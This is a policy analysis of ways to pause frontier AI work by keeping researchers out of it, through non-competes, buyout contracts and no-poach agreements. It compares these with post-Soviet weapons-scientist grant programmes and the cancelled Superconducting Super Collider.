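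A company could also respond to a walkout by giving its agents more freedom, which would be dangerous if the people who check the agents' results had stopped work. This is another reason for signers to keep doing safety research. If agents keep improving as fast as they did between March and October, researchers who spend a year organising a walkout may find that their companies need them much less by the time it begins.

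## Paying researchers to sit out: garden leave and non-compete clauses

Researchers who walked out would lose their pay, but AI companies already pay some researchers to stay out of the field for a while. The companies do this to keep secrets from rivals, not to slow AI down. Still, this practice is the closest thing to a test of the suggestion, made in online debates about AI safety, that somebody should pay capabilities researchers to stop.

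### Google DeepMind's contracts in Britain

In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-compete clauses to keep some departing staff in Britain from joining rivals. Former employees said that people working on Gemini, Google's main family of language models, typically had to wait six months, and some senior researchers a year. Google kept paying some of them while they waited. The company replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used the clauses selectively, but it did not say how many people they covered.

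Researchers complained about the wait even though they were paid. One former employee doubted that anyone would want to hire someone who couldn't start for a year, because a year is so long in AI. Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind for Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind staff contacted him every week, desperate to escape their notice periods and non-competes. Microsoft was competing for the same people, so he had an interest in ending the clauses. But the complaints fit what is known about researchers' motives, since someone who values being at the frontier loses a lot in a year away from it.

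Garden leave and non-compete clauses both keep people from joining a rival, but at different times. On garden leave, someone who has resigned stays at home on full pay until their notice period ends, and cannot start another job because they are still an employee. A non-compete clause applies after the job has ended, and British law does not require the employer to pay for that time, although French, German and Italian law does.

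Even a year's wait might not stop people from leaving a paused company. If the hypothetical 27-year-old engineer's employer paused alone, staying would cost the engineer $2 million over four years. Leaving would cost $1 million if the engineer spent a year on salary with no shares vesting and then joined a rival on the old terms. The engineer would therefore still do better to leave, provided the rival was willing to wait. The paused company would lose the engineer after keeping the engineer's knowledge from its competitors for a year.

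### The law in California and Britain

OpenAI and Anthropic can't copy DeepMind's contracts for their staff in San Francisco. California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has treated them as void no matter where the employee signed them. Garden leave is not much use there either, because most employees can resign without notice. A company can still sue a former employee for taking trade secrets to a rival, but not simply for taking the job.

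In 2025 Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, banned non-compete clauses only for employees earning less than about $123,000, well below what AI researchers earn. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationally in 2024, but a court in Texas struck down the rule before it took effect. In September 2025 the agency dropped its appeal and opened a public inquiry instead.

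In Britain, a non-compete clause is enforceable only if the employer can show it is reasonable. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have one, typically lasting around six months. Courts are likely to accept a clause longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Many people obey clauses that a court might well reject, because if they lost they would generally have to pay the employer's legal costs.

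British AI founders want the government to restrict these contracts. In September 2026, 22 founders and executives signed an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. They called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem", because companies are reluctant to drop their restrictions while competitors keep theirs (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). Former DeepMind staff founded Inherent Labs, the start-up that published the letter (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*).

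Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called non-competes a "drag on innovation" and promised a law to stop them from hindering hiring by start-ups and growing companies. He gave no timetable and did not say whom the law would cover (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The autumn Budget added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

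The options in the working paper would affect a senior DeepMind researcher very differently:

- A three-month limit would cut a year's wait to three months.
- A ban below a salary threshold would probably change nothing, because the researcher earns too much.
- A ban below the threshold and a time limit above it, which the competition regulator, the CMA (2026), supports, would shorten the wait to whatever the limit was.
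- A complete ban would remove the non-compete but leave garden leave in place.

Employers would probably respond to a complete ban on non-competes by using more garden leave, as *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) predicts. The working paper counts this as a possible benefit to workers, who would at least be paid while they waited. But the government's AI minister says it may also restrict long notice periods. If it made both changes, DeepMind's researchers in London could leave a paused employer almost as easily as researchers in San Francisco can.

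Much of the case against non-competes rests on evidence that they slow the spread of ideas, an effect that supporters of a pause might welcome. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study finding that stricter enforcement makes employees more likely to stay with their employer, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. It also cites an FTC estimate that a national ban would increase patents by 20 to 34% a year. But researchers disagree about whether a ban would increase innovation overall, since companies might spend less on research if they expected their staff to take the results elsewhere. The evidence comes from the whole economy, so it is a poor guide to how much non-competes slow frontier AI.

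### What a buyout contract would need

The forum suggestion goes further than garden leave, with a fund that would pay capabilities researchers to sign binding contracts not to work on similar projects for a set time. A larger version would be to buy most of the West's frontier AI projects and close them for perhaps a trillion dollars, though that would no longer be enough to buy even OpenAI. Contracts with individual researchers would be much cheaper, although matching OpenAI's average stock award for 5,000 people would still cost $7.5 billion a year.

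The contract would first have to define the banned work. The easiest way is to list companies that the researcher may not join, because anyone can check where a person works. But if Anthropic were on the list, the researcher could not do safety research there, yet could still do capabilities research at a new start-up not on the list. The contract could instead ban certain tasks, such as designing training methods for general-purpose models. That is closer to what the fund wants to stop, but it would lead to arguments over cases like an engineer who repairs a reinforcement learning environment. A sensible compromise would ban employment at the listed companies, except in safety roles approved by an independent panel, and ban a short list of tasks everywhere else.

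The length of paid leave is hard to set because nobody knows how long a pause will need to last. Six months or a year would match existing practice. A researcher who stayed away for five years would lose most of their specialist skills and would probably want far more money. The fund could offer one-year contracts with an option to renew, but then many researchers might return to work at the same time.

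The fund would also need to detect breaches. It would usually hear about a new job at an AI company, since colleagues talk and many people announce their moves. Unpaid advice to a former colleague would be almost impossible to detect. Large experiments need thousands of chips, so a researcher running them secretly would generally need help from a company that had the chips. The fund could reward that company's staff for reporting the work.

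These contracts might be hard to enforce even after a clear breach. California's statute voids contracts that restrain anyone from a "lawful profession, trade, or business", whether or not the other party is an employer. In England an employer can defend a non-compete by showing that it protects a legitimate business interest, such as trade secrets. A charity that wanted to slow AI would have no trade secrets to protect, so a court might well refuse to enforce its contract.

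The fund would therefore have to rely on money to keep researchers to the contract. It could pay them monthly and hold back a large sum until the end, which they would lose if they broke the contract. This would work only while the remaining payments were worth more than a rival's offer, and Meta has offered some researchers more than $100 million. California courts have refused to let employers withhold benefits from people who joined competitors, so withholding the final payment might be open to legal challenge. Hiring the researchers for other work would be simpler, because even in California an employer can forbid its current staff to work for a rival.

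### The problem of replacement

Suppose a fund pays 200 researchers to stop for two years, and their employers need nine months, on average, to find and train equally good replacements (the figures are invented). The fund pays for 4,800 months of absence, but the companies lose only 1,800 months of work. If replacement took 18 months, they would lose 3,600.

The buyout would also encourage people to enter the field. With 200 experts gone, companies would offer higher pay to those who remained and to newcomers who could learn the same skills. Some people might become capabilities researchers hoping the fund would pay them to stop. The fund could prevent this by paying only people who had the job before it announced the scheme. But after one buyout, ambitious students could reasonably bet on a second.

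The first people to accept would often be those whose departure mattered least, such as researchers who were exhausted, close to retiring or already planning to resign. The keenest researchers would need much more persuading. The fund could offer more to researchers it considered especially hard to replace, but they would then have an incentive to exaggerate their plans to stay.

Supporters of a buyout can reply that much of what these researchers know is hard to learn. They have seen large training runs fail and know which problems matter, and their companies publish little of this. A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* estimates that fewer than a few thousand people have ever had access to large clusters of AI chips, but expects the shortage of such people to end once tens of thousands of newcomers have learned the work.

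DeepMind's contracts are weak evidence that experience is scarce. Google must think it worthwhile to pay some people not to work, but it may mainly want to keep its current plans from rivals. Those plans go out of date within a year. Someone who knew them could be very valuable to a rival this month and still be fairly easy for Google to replace.

A buyout could be worthwhile even if it caused only a short delay, since a few months might help governments finish negotiating an agreement. But if it covered only American companies, it would probably gain less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, because MIRI expects the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months. The delay would be wasted if the companies' safety researchers accepted the buyout too, so the fund should not offer it to them.

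The best reply is that a law banning the work would eliminate the vacancies. If no company may train a more capable model, none can hire a replacement to help train one, and students have much less reason to learn how. The same commenter thinks a pause is probably impossible unless several major governments restrict access to AI, but adds that governments can be part of the problem, since tens of thousands of people worked eagerly on nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite knowing the danger to their own countries. A ban would therefore have to cover government laboratories as well as companies.

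With such a ban, paying researchers would no longer be the main way to stop the work, but it could still make them less likely to lobby against the ban, break it secretly or move to a country without one. The fund could also pay much less for each contract, because it would have no lawful rival to outbid. Without a ban, buying out researchers looks like poor value, except for the few who would take longest to replace.

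### Why companies cannot agree not to hire each other's staff

An agreement between AI companies not to hire one another's researchers would keep staff in place during a pause at almost no cost to the companies. It would probably be illegal in the United States, where Silicon Valley companies have tried something similar.

In the 2000s Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and several other companies agreed not to approach each other's employees. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, complained to Eric Schmidt, his counterpart at Google, and Google dismissed the recruiter. The Department of Justice sued six companies in 2010, and they settled by promising to end the practice. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action, arguing that the agreements had kept their pay down. The companies settled for a total of $435 million, or about $6,800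 per employee before lawyers' fees. The department has since warned that it may treat such agreements as crimes.

Agreements between companies not to poach each other's staff differ from non-competes because the employees never sign them, may not know about them and receive nothing in return. Other countries are acting against them too. Australia published draft laws in September 2026 that would crack down on them, according to its assistant competition minister (Leigh, 2026, *Doorstop Interview*).

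AI companies would have a better motive than the companies in the earlier case, but their engineers would lose job offers in the same way. American courts are sometimes more lenient towards a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project, so the companies could argue that the no-hire rule was a necessary part of a wider safety agreement. That argument would be risky, because the wider agreement might itself be illegal.

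In a lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow their progress, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that their case rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing AI and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with it. Publicly agreeing with an essay is much weaker evidence of a deal than the emails in the no-poaching case. But the suit shows that companies risk litigation even for discussing a slowdown, and a written promise not to hire each other's researchers would give those researchers a much stronger case than the subscribers have.

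Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin its safety work. Neither approach would clearly protect a no-hire agreement, so a waiver meant to support a pause would have to cover recruitment explicitly. The companies could also ask for a law that paused all of them. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

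Until the law changes, each company can still try to keep its own staff, for example by promising extra shares to researchers who stay until the end of a pause or by writing longer garden leave into its British contracts. It would need to decide on these measures independently, because agreeing on them with rivals could bring back the antitrust problem.

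## Programmes for Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments and Japan paid its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons scientists to do civilian research, mostly in the same laboratories as before. Tens of thousands of scientists took part. Few seem to have sold their skills to hostile states, but it is hard to say how much the programmes had to do with that. MIRI's draft treaty on AI cites the programmes as a precedent, and they are the closest one for using pay and projects to move people with dangerous expertise into other work. A fund that only paid AI researchers to stay out of their field would leave them with nothing to do.

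### The fear of 1992

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. Nuclear physicists looked for work as tram operators and went on hunger strike. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, who ran the nuclear weapons centre Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself. His employees had not been paid for more than five months and were "close to starvation", PONARS Eurasia reports.

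Western governments feared that Soviet weapons scientists would go to work for countries that wanted such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. In 1991 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 60,000 Soviet experts might be tempted by such work. The National Academies warned that even one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, could do damage.

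Moving the scientists to the United States was not practical. The Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev said that the Russian government would never have let people in such sensitive jobs work for the Americans, and American officials worried about admitting spies (Government Executive, *Avoiding Armageddon*, 1999). On 17 February 1992, the US secretary of state, James Baker, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, announced a new body to fund the scientists' civilian research, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) (Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

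### How the Moscow centre worked

Russia, the United States, Japan and the European Community signed the ISTC's founding agreement in 1992, but the centre did not start work in Moscow until March 1994, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). The Defense Department first paid the American contribution from a budget for dismantling Soviet weapons, and the State Department took over in fiscal year 1996. Canada, Norway, Finland, Sweden, South Korea and some businesses also gave money.

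The Council's chapter *The ISTC After Two Years* describes how a project won approval:

1. A team at a research institute wrote a proposal. The centre's project managers spent a lot of time helping, because few Soviet scientists had ever competed for a grant. They encouraged teams to name a Western collaborator.
2. The Russian side screened the proposal.
3. Each funding party reviewed it. In the United States, staff of the national laboratories judged the science, and a group of government agencies checked that the project met American policy.
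4. A scientific advisory committee reported to the centre's governing board, which decided what to fund.

The projects varied widely. At Arzamas-16, one of the two Soviet centres for designing nuclear weapons, one team used a laser to look for leaks in gas pipelines and another built a container for transporting explosives. Aircraft engineers worked on reducing drag, and chemists studied Alzheimer's disease.

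By 1999 the scientists were paid every quarter by wire from London, once they had handed in financial and technical reports. Russia and Ukraine had agreed not to tax the grants directly. The US Energy Department later used the ISTC to send money straight to scientists' personal bank accounts. This bypassed the institutes, which were struggling to pay their bills and might have kept the money. One scientist told the Council's committee, with some surprise, that the ISTC was not corrupt.

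**Who counted as a weapons scientist** depended mainly on what the scientists said about themselves. The ISTC set no minimum share of weapons experts for a team, but the United States funded only projects in which at least 60% of the staff had weapons-related experience. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the checks in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). Participants in American-funded projects declared their own experience, and their institute's director and then the responsible ministry certified the declaration. The Russian government refused to provide the scientists' CVs, and ISTC officials admitted that they could not verify anyone's background. A director could lose the grant if the team fell short of 60%, so the certificates were weak evidence of weapons experience.

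**Monitoring** of the work was somewhat better than monitoring of the people. Teams reported every quarter, project managers were supposed to visit at least once a year, and auditors checked the accounts. In 1995 each manager was already responsible for about 16 projects, and the Council's committee worried that the staff would soon be overstretched. Audits at Arzamas-16 were particularly awkward because some of the civilian work took place in classified areas. Some Russian researchers and officials there suspected that visitors from countries without nuclear weapons were looking for secrets.

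The grants typically paid for only half of a researcher's time. Congress's auditors reported in 1995 that most participants still worked for weapons institutes and might spend the rest of their time on weapons. ISTC officials replied that they had only tried to make scientists less likely to help other countries, not to stop all weapons research in the former Soviet Union. The Council's committee found no evidence that ISTC money supported military work. But an institute can more easily afford to keep a weapons designer when half the salary comes from abroad, so the grants may have helped Russia's own weapons programme even if they paid only for civilian work.

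The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine founded a sister organisation, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which began work in 1995 and later opened branches in several other former Soviet republics. Over three decades it allocated more than $470 million to nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave it and 65 other international organisations.

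### What the ISTC achieved

By March 1996, two years after the Moscow centre opened, its grants had paid part of the salaries of about 12,500 scientists and engineers, most of whom had skills related to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that by December 2007 the centre had funded 2,578 proposals, worth $785.2 million, with 69,218 participants. That comes to about $11,300 per participant, some of which will have paid for things other than salaries. By September 2010 total funding had reached $836 million.

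The Council's committee concluded in 1996 that the ISTC had met its main aim of giving weapons scientists other work. The committee visited or met people from 13 institutes with grants and talked to about 100 scientists, who were very grateful. Its conclusion is good evidence that the ISTC reached the right people, but weaker evidence that it changed what they did, because the committee did not compare them with scientists who had no grant.

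The committee was less impressed by some other results. Only 7% of the scientists with grants had a background in chemical or biological weapons, which the committee thought too few for the size of the threat. The ISTC had also made little progress connecting research with the market. Russian industry had hardly any money to develop new products, and many researchers assumed that customers would want whatever they had made. Grant holders at several institutes complained that the Americans who had enthusiastically supported their proposals then took little part in the research.

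ISTC money mattered much more in some places than in others. At Arzamas-16, about 50 projects supported some 1,200 of the roughly 20,000 staff. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow got less than 2% of its budget from the ISTC.

Russia lost interest as its economy recovered. A deputy head of its atomic energy agency said in 2006 that it no longer needed American assistance. Lincoln Daily News (2011) reports that the US Congress objected to the spending in 2008, after discovering that some of the institutes receiving American money were also working on Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree in 2010 that put the Moscow centre's future in doubt, and by 2011 Russia had announced that it would withdraw. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* links the decision to a wider loss of political influence among Russian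 scientists, who had been the programme's main supporters at home.

### Whether the grants changed scientists' minds

The State Department wanted to know whether the ISTC worked, so it paid Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber to survey Russian scientists. Between November 2002 and January 2003, interviewers from a Russian polling firm questioned 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. They took random samples of scientists who had received ISTC money, those who had applied without success, and those who had never applied. Only 7.4% of the scientists they contacted refused to take part.

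*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth of the scientists surveyed said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. The survey named Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea. The figure was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

That conclusion is too strong for this kind of comparison, because the ISTC did not award its grants at random. Recipients had to write a convincing proposal and were more likely to have foreign contacts. They probably had better prospects in Russia or the West, and would have been less interested in a job in North Korea even without a grant. The economist Ina Ganguli explains in the 2011 version of *Saving Soviet Science*, her study of another grant programme, that simple comparisons tend to exaggerate the effect of grants for this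 reason.

Selection alone could produce a gap as large as the one Ball and Gerber found. In an example where **all the figures are invented**, half of 100 scientists are well connected abroad. In that half, 10% would consider working in a rogue state and 80% win a grant. In the other half, 30% would consider it and 20% win a grant. The example also assumes that the grants don't affect anyone's willingness to work in a rogue state.

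| | Scientists | Would consider a rogue state | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grant holders | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| Others | 50 | 13 | 26% |

A survey would show grant holders to be about half as likely to consider leaving, even though the grants had no effect at all.

Another of the survey's results is some evidence against this explanation. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a 2005 conference paper on the same data, reports that Russian grants did not make scientists any less willing to work in rogue states. If grants simply went to the ablest people, holders of Russian grants should also have been less willing. But the result doesn't settle the matter, because Western grants were also more likely to go to people with Western contacts, which was presumably much less true of Russian grants.

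The 20% figure is also a poor measure of the danger. A biologist who would consider a university post in Tehran counts towards it as much as a bomb designer does. Scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the rest. Telling an interviewer that they would consider a move did not commit them to making it, and the survey took place after the worst years. In focus groups in October 2001, nuclear physicists had already said that grants and contracts let them earn a decent living (*From Crisis to Transition*).

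The survey also missed the people who worried governments most. The Russian authorities would not let Ball and Gerber into the closed nuclear institutes, so all 602 scientists worked in open ones. In 2004 Ball and Gerber surveyed 600 people at closed biological institutes, but they had to use the institutes' own employees as interviewers. They left those answers out of their 2008 article because the respondents probably knew their interviewers.

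Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian social scientist, surveyed staff inside five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001). The Endowment thought his results showed a high potential for a significant percentage of weapons experts to sell their services. The ISTC had begun sending money to the nuclear centres seven years earlier, so the grants had evidently not removed the temptation.

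Ganguli's research offers better evidence of cause and effect, though it concerns ordinary scientists. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave more than 26,000 of them $500 each, about a year's salary. To save time, his foundation simply required applicants to have published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. Ganguli compared scientists who just met this requirement with those who just missed it, since the two groups were probably much alike apart from the money, and found that the grants more than doubled publications and kept people in science. The published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), reports long-lasting effects.

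The $500 grants seem to have kept some scientists in Moscow from emigrating, but did not do so elsewhere. Soros gave another $1,000 to the research teams of the best scientists, which probably made emigration easier by keeping their research good enough to interest foreign employers. Most emigrants went to the United States, Israel or Europe. The study therefore shows that a small grant can keep a scientist at work when there is hardly any other money, but it doesn't show that the grant prevents scientists from building weapons for Iran.

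Few Russian scientists appear to have sold their secrets by 2000, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen, according to *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000). Those who left for such work were no more use to a foreign weapons programme than those with ISTC grants, so much of the danger disappeared without help from the programmes. The Russian government also seemed to control the movement of staff at Arzamas-16, and allowed very little emigration.

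The known cases may not be the only ones. About 300 former employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the West and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries that wanted such weapons. Expertise could also spread without anyone emigrating. For national security reasons, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg in July 1998 (Parrish and Robinson, 2000). In 2011 attention turned to Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute. He denied having helped Iran's nuclear programme and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons (*Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, The Diplomat, 2011).

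### The search for lasting private jobs

The ISTC's grants ended after a year or two, and the scientists then needed another grant or another job. In 1994 the US Energy Department set up a second programme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, to find them permanent work in private companies. It topped up scientists' salaries while they developed a product, and later required an American partner company to match the government's contribution in cash or in kind. Twelve of the department's laboratories supervised the projects. By 2007 the programme had spent about $309 million. The department reported that the programme had supported more than 16,770 people and created 2,790 lasting private jobs.

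GAO examined both claims and found them overstated. It started with the records of 97 projects for which it had complete payment information:

- Of the 6,453 people paid, 3,472 (54%) did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out.
- 972 people (15%) were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed and were unlikely to have worked on its weapons. They received about $3.6 million.
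- In 58 of the 97 projects, fewer than 60% of participants had Soviet-era weapons experience, the minimum that the department's own rules required.

The department had reviewed some of the teams, but their membership then changed almost completely. It approved a project to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine after reviewing 18 people, but the project paid 24, only five of whom were on the original list. Another project's proposal listed 27 people, and the project paid 152. In 2007 GAO's staff visited a Russian institute where an American laboratory official was confident that former biological weapons scientists worked. The project's leader told them that neither he nor the institute had ever worked on such weapons, and the department cancelled the project.

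The 54% may be somewhat too high. Some Russian scientists probably concealed their experience, since laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them even to ask about it. GAO also chose its projects by judgement and could analyse only those with good records, so the percentages may not hold for all 929. But secrecy cannot explain all the missing experience, because about one participant in seven was born too late to have any.

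Institute directors had good reason to include younger people, as officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit, hire and keep younger scientists. The United States meant the programme to draw people out of weapons institutes, so helping the institutes replace them was close to the opposite of its purpose.

Some American laboratories defended paying younger scientists. Officials at Lawrence Livermore argued that older scientists could pass on their knowledge of weapons, so everyone at the same institute was a possible risk. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify continuing the programme for as long as the institutes kept hiring.

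The count of jobs was even less reliable. The department relied on an annual survey of the American companies, and did not check their answers. One company official had estimated the number of jobs by dividing what the firm spent at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of an engineer in its Moscow office. Nearly a third of the 2,790 jobs, 898 of them, were part-time, and the people in them could keep working at their old institutes. GAO's visits and interviews turned up some large differences:

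| Project | Jobs reported | What GAO found |
|---|---:|---|
| Radioisotopes, Institute for Nuclear Research | 350 | No more than 160 people at the institute, mostly part-time |
| Two projects with one American company | 250 | At the institute GAO visited for one of them, production had not started and no scientist had moved to it |
| Thorium fuel, Kurchatov Institute and others | 510 | Another Energy Department contract paid for over 400; no more than 12 people were still involved |

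Even if all 2,790 jobs had existed, the programme would have spent about $110,000 per job. This measure is harsh because the money also supported thousands of other people for a time, but private jobs were supposed to make further support unnecessary.

The Energy Department had also never decided when to end the programme. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes told GAO that they now paid salaries regularly and that there was little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern. They were more worried about losing staff to the United States and Western Europe. The State Department had stopped treating some institutes as needing help from the ISTC and its sister centre, but the Energy Department was still funding 35 projects at 17 of them. It had also extended the programme to Iraq and Libya, which one senior official said was partly to keep it relevant. Of the $934,000 spent on Libya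 by May 2007, 97% went to the department's own laboratories.

The Energy Department accepted 8 of GAO's 11 recommendations and said it was already making changes. It rejected the most important one, a full reassessment of the programme, because it believed earlier reviews had shown a continuing need. GAO answered that those reviews, from 2004 and 2006, had covered several programmes together, one of which had since closed. The department also rejected a recommendation to keep the laboratories' share of spending below the legal limit of 35%. During the audit, its officials had argued that Russia's recovery was uneven, that many institutes were still vulnerable, and that hostile states might try to recruit particular scientists even though a mass exodus was unlikely. Those points justify a much smaller programme aimed at specific people, which is roughly what GAO wanted.

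The scientists complained that the money arrived late. The department and its contractors reviewed each payment so many times that scientists regularly waited three months to a year to be paid for finished work. Despite these reviews, the department paid many people with no weapons experience.

### How AI developers differ

Soviet weapons scientists were poor, so small grants made a large difference to them. A $500 grant from Soros equalled a year's salary, while OpenAI's average stock award in 2025 was 3,000 times as much. The $836 million that the ISTC allocated in its first 16 years would cover awards of that size for 5,000 AI developers for about six weeks. Ganguli attributes the strong effect of the Soros grants to the lack of other funding, which is another reason not to expect similar results from grants to AI developers in San Francisco.

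Besides money, the ISTC's grants gave scientists contact with foreign colleagues after years of isolation. The Council's committee thought that international recognition also gave demoralised scientists a sense that their work still had meaning. AI developers are not isolated, so the nearest equivalent to these benefits for them may be the freedom to publish.

The weapons scientists' employer had also stopped paying them properly, so the ISTC did not have to outbid it, and institute directors were glad of the help. A paused AI company could keep paying its staff, and its rivals might want to hire them too. The company's managers might also be less welcoming of outside help than the institute directors were, because they would want their best people available when the pause ended.

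The ISTC's half-time grants are the least useful part of the precedent for a pause. Russia kept its weapons programme, and the scientists could work on it for the rest of the week, because the ISTC was trying to stop knowledge from reaching other countries, not to stop the work itself. A programme for AI developers during a pause would have to stop both, so it could not let an engineer spend half the week on safety research and the other half making models more capable.

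Finally, few lawful employers wanted to hire someone who could design a warhead or prepare anthrax for use as a weapon. That made it hard for the scientists to sell their dangerous skills openly, but it also made civilian jobs hard to find, as the Energy Department discovered. By contrast, software firms, banks and drug companies would hire many AI developers, so a programme would rarely need to invent jobs for them. But unless the pause covered every major country, employers in the countries outside it could also lawfully hire developers for their dangerous skills.

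## Two closures ordered by governments: the Super Collider and German coal

In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. Congress gave the staff severance pay but no other project to work on, and banks and software firms hired some of the physicists who lost their jobs. Germany did far more for its coal workers when it decided to stop burning coal for electricity. It negotiated the closure with unions, companies and coal regions, and promised them tens of billions of euros. The physicists resembled AI developers much more closely than the coal workers did, but the German settlement is the better test of whether a government can buy consent to a closure.

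### The end of the Super Collider

The Super Collider was designed to send beams of protons around a 54-mile tunnel near Waxahachie, south of Dallas, and smash them together. Physicists hoped to learn why particles have the masses they do. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to $11 billion, and on 19 October 1993 the House of Representatives voted by 264 to 159 to stop funding it (Blyth, 2014, *The legacy of the Superconducting Super Collider*). The project had already cost about $2 billion.

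Particle physicists had long been an elite in Washington and held many of the best advisory posts, but they couldn't save the Super Collider. Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994) reports that the laboratory had placed orders in 46 states, but most of the orders were too small for local politicians to care about. Some prominent physicists opposed the collider because they thought other research deserved the money. Its main supporter in the Senate, J. Bennett Johnston, was reportedly disappointed that many particle physicists had stayed out of the fight.

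A prestigious workforce is therefore not always much of an obstacle to a closure. But closing the collider was easier than pausing AI would be, because the collider depended on public money and Congress only had to stop providing it. AI companies raise their own money, so a government would have to forbid their work and enforce the ban against employers who can afford extensive lobbying.

The collider had about 2,250 staff in October 1993 (The Battalion, *Super Collider closing forces scientists to discover new jobs in private sector*, 1994). Congress set aside $640 million for the shutdown and allowed up to 90 days' pay from the date of notice, plus help with relocation (AIP, *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC*, 1993). The Energy Department settled on 60 days' pay, a $15,000 allowance, and continued life and health insurance. It later extended these benefits to workers at three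 subcontractors' magnet factories, raising the number eligible to 2,595 and the cost to $78 million (GAO, *Federal Research*, 1994).

That comes to about $30,000 per person. The laboratory's payroll was a little over $12 million a month for 2,100 people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Picking Up the Pieces Of the Super Collider*, so the package was worth roughly five months of average pay. That gave people a fair amount of time to look for a job, and the department also paid for help with the search, but it didn't offer them more research to do.

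Nearly 2,000 people received termination notices between Thanksgiving and Christmas. The first 346 were due to leave on 24 January 1994, and managers expected fewer than 1,000 to remain by the end of March. Meanwhile, staff had little to do except archive drawings and data, and an electrical engineer told the Monitor that he and his colleagues had time for an extra hand of bridge at lunch.

A committee led by Robert White, president of the National Academy of Engineering, urged Texas to keep about 100 of the best scientists and engineers, at a cost of $20 million to $30 million a year, while it decided what to do with the site. The committee argued that the magnets and refrigeration plant would be of little use without people who understood them, and that Texas would have only a few months in which it could keep those people. A panel appointed by the governor also wanted to retain 100 scientists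 for a year, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

Every plan to reuse the site failed. In May 1995 the Texas legislature refused to pay the running costs of a proposed cancer-treatment centre, and in June the last of the collider's 190 physicists with doctorates left for another job (Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995)). An AI company that planned to resume work after a pause would have more reason than Texas did to keep a core team, but just as little time to persuade its members to stay.

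### Where the physicists and engineers went

The best available figure is an estimate in *Science*, cited by *Physics Today*, that about half of the collider's physicists had found work outside physics by October 1994. That was only a year after the vote, and some physicists were still employed on the shutdown. The estimate doesn't cover the engineers, technicians and office staff, who made up most of the workforce.

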